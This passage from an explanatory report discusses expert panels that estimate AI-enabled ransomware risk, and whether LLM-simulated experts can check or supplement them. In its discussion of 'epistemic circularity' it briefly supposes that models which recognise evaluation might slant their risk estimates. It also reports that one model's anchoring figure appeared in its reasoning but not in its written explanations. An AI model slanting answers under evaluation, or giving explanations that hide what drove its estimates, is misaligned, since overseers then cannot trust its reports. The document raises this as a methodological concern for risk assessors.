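SaferAI's ransomware study is the most detailed record of how a panel of this size handles such questions. SaferAI recruited nine cybersecurity experts for the panel. It says the work also requires knowledge of AI, but does not report how much each member had.

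Murray and colleagues checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the rest of the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range around each estimate and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group's mean. The correlations for the nine experts ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore tended to give wider ranges when they were further from the group, as one might hope, while at least one was about as sure of unusual answers as of ordinary ones.

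A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who knows something the rest of the panel doesn't should be both confident and far from the group, and two-field experts and insiders are the most likely to be in that position. So an organiser shouldn't use this measure to set weights. It is better for deciding whom the facilitator should question. A member who gives a narrow range far from everyone else's either has evidence to share or is overconfident, and the facilitator can find out which during the discussion. Anyone who repeats the calculation should first put the widths on a common scale, because a range in dollars will be wider than a range of probabilities.

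The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Lorenz and Fritz report that, for an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the panel's final medians were 30 groups, up from a baseline of 10, and 400 attempts per group each year, up from 200. Together, these medians imply six times as many attacks, before counting any change in the chance of success. In the first round, the mean estimate for the number of groups was 52. The gap between that mean and the later median suggests that a few people gave much higher figures than the rest, though some may also have lowered theirs after the discussion.

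A few high answers can dominate the mean. The panel's mean estimate of total risk was above the middle half of the distribution. Suppose that eight experts think AI triples expected losses and a ninth thinks it multiplies them by 100. The mean multiplier is then nearly 14, while the median is 3. An organiser should publish both, and recalculate the mean with each expert left out in turn. If it falls from 14 to 3 when one expert is left out, readers need to know that expert's reasons.

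Those reasons may be missing. The nine experts left about 13% of their explanations blank, and the rest averaged 234 characters, or about two sentences. One careful explanation for each node would probably be more useful than a brief one for each of the node's five levels of AI ability.

### Simulated experts as a check

Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with simulated experts in about 11 minutes for $11 using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and for $76 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The human version took weeks or months. If the simulated answers were reliable, an organiser could use them to check a small panel or to fill in nodes that the panel had no time for.

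SaferAI built its simulated panel by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The difference in total risk was much larger, and in some cases the human experts estimated an increase more than ten times as great. This can happen because multiplying estimates compounds their errors. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be.

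Part of the gap may come from the wording of the ransom question. A figure 70% below $550,000 is exactly $165,000, so SaferAI's simulated experts may have made the same choice as those of Lorenz and Fritz. Neither paper makes this connection, and the simulated experts also gave low figures for other quantities, but this explanation would be easy to test. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all their simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

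Their results also show that simulated experts are not always more cautious than people. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI system:

| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

GPT-5.1's estimate of the number of groups was close to the human panel's, while Claude Opus 4.1's was almost six times as high. Both models listed the same obstacles for criminals, such as police attention and a crowded market, but derived very different estimates from them. An organiser who had used only one of these models would not have seen this disagreement. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's paper on the ransomware study, so the two pieces of research are not fully independent.

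The strongest evidence for simulated experts comes from questions with known answers. When Lorenz and Fritz held back benchmark scores and asked the two models to estimate them, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of about five percentage points. The models did much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. These tests cover what AI systems can do, so they don't show that a model can judge what criminals would do with them.

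Simulated experts also agree with each other too much. Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After an exchange of summaries, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five simulated specialists on one model therefore provide something closer to one opinion than to five. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found the same lack of variety when they compared six models with six people who monitor company networks for attacks. They concluded that simulated experts are useful for trying out a survey but not for replacing the experts. Their sample was tiny and their models, such as GPT-4o, are old, but the newer models in the other two studies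 had the same weakness.

A more basic objection is that AI would be judging AI, using a tool with the same kind of design as the system it assesses. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity". A language model might overrate the skills that language models appear to have on tests. As models become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, they might also slant their answers. Policymakers may distrust such estimates in any case. Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out simulated experts, given how few human ones there are, but they want human experts to oversee them.

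The objection is serious, and tests with known answers only partly meet it, because a model could be accurate about benchmark scores and still slant an estimate of risk. Reading the model's explanations is not enough either. In the ransom question, most of the experts simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 started from $165,000, but that figure appeared only in the record of the model's reasoning, not in the written explanations. A sensible precaution is to treat a model like an employee of its developer, which means not asking it to judge that company's systems and comparing it with models from other developers.

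Within those limits, simulated experts can expose ambiguous questions before the human panel meets and help decide where human hours should go. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between different models is a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one simulated panel, so a node on which several models give very different answers is a good candidate for human attention. The simulated experts' estimates should appear separately from the human ones and carry no weight in the total.

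Simulated experts can't provide the missing comparison between two-field and one-field experts. An organiser could prompt one simulated virologist to know machine learning and another to know nothing about it, but both would run on the same model. Lorenz and Fritz found that replacing their security specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimate by only two or three percentage points. If the two simulated virologists gave similar estimates, the organiser would learn that the prompt had little effect on the model, but not whether real virologists with and without machine learning knowledge differ.
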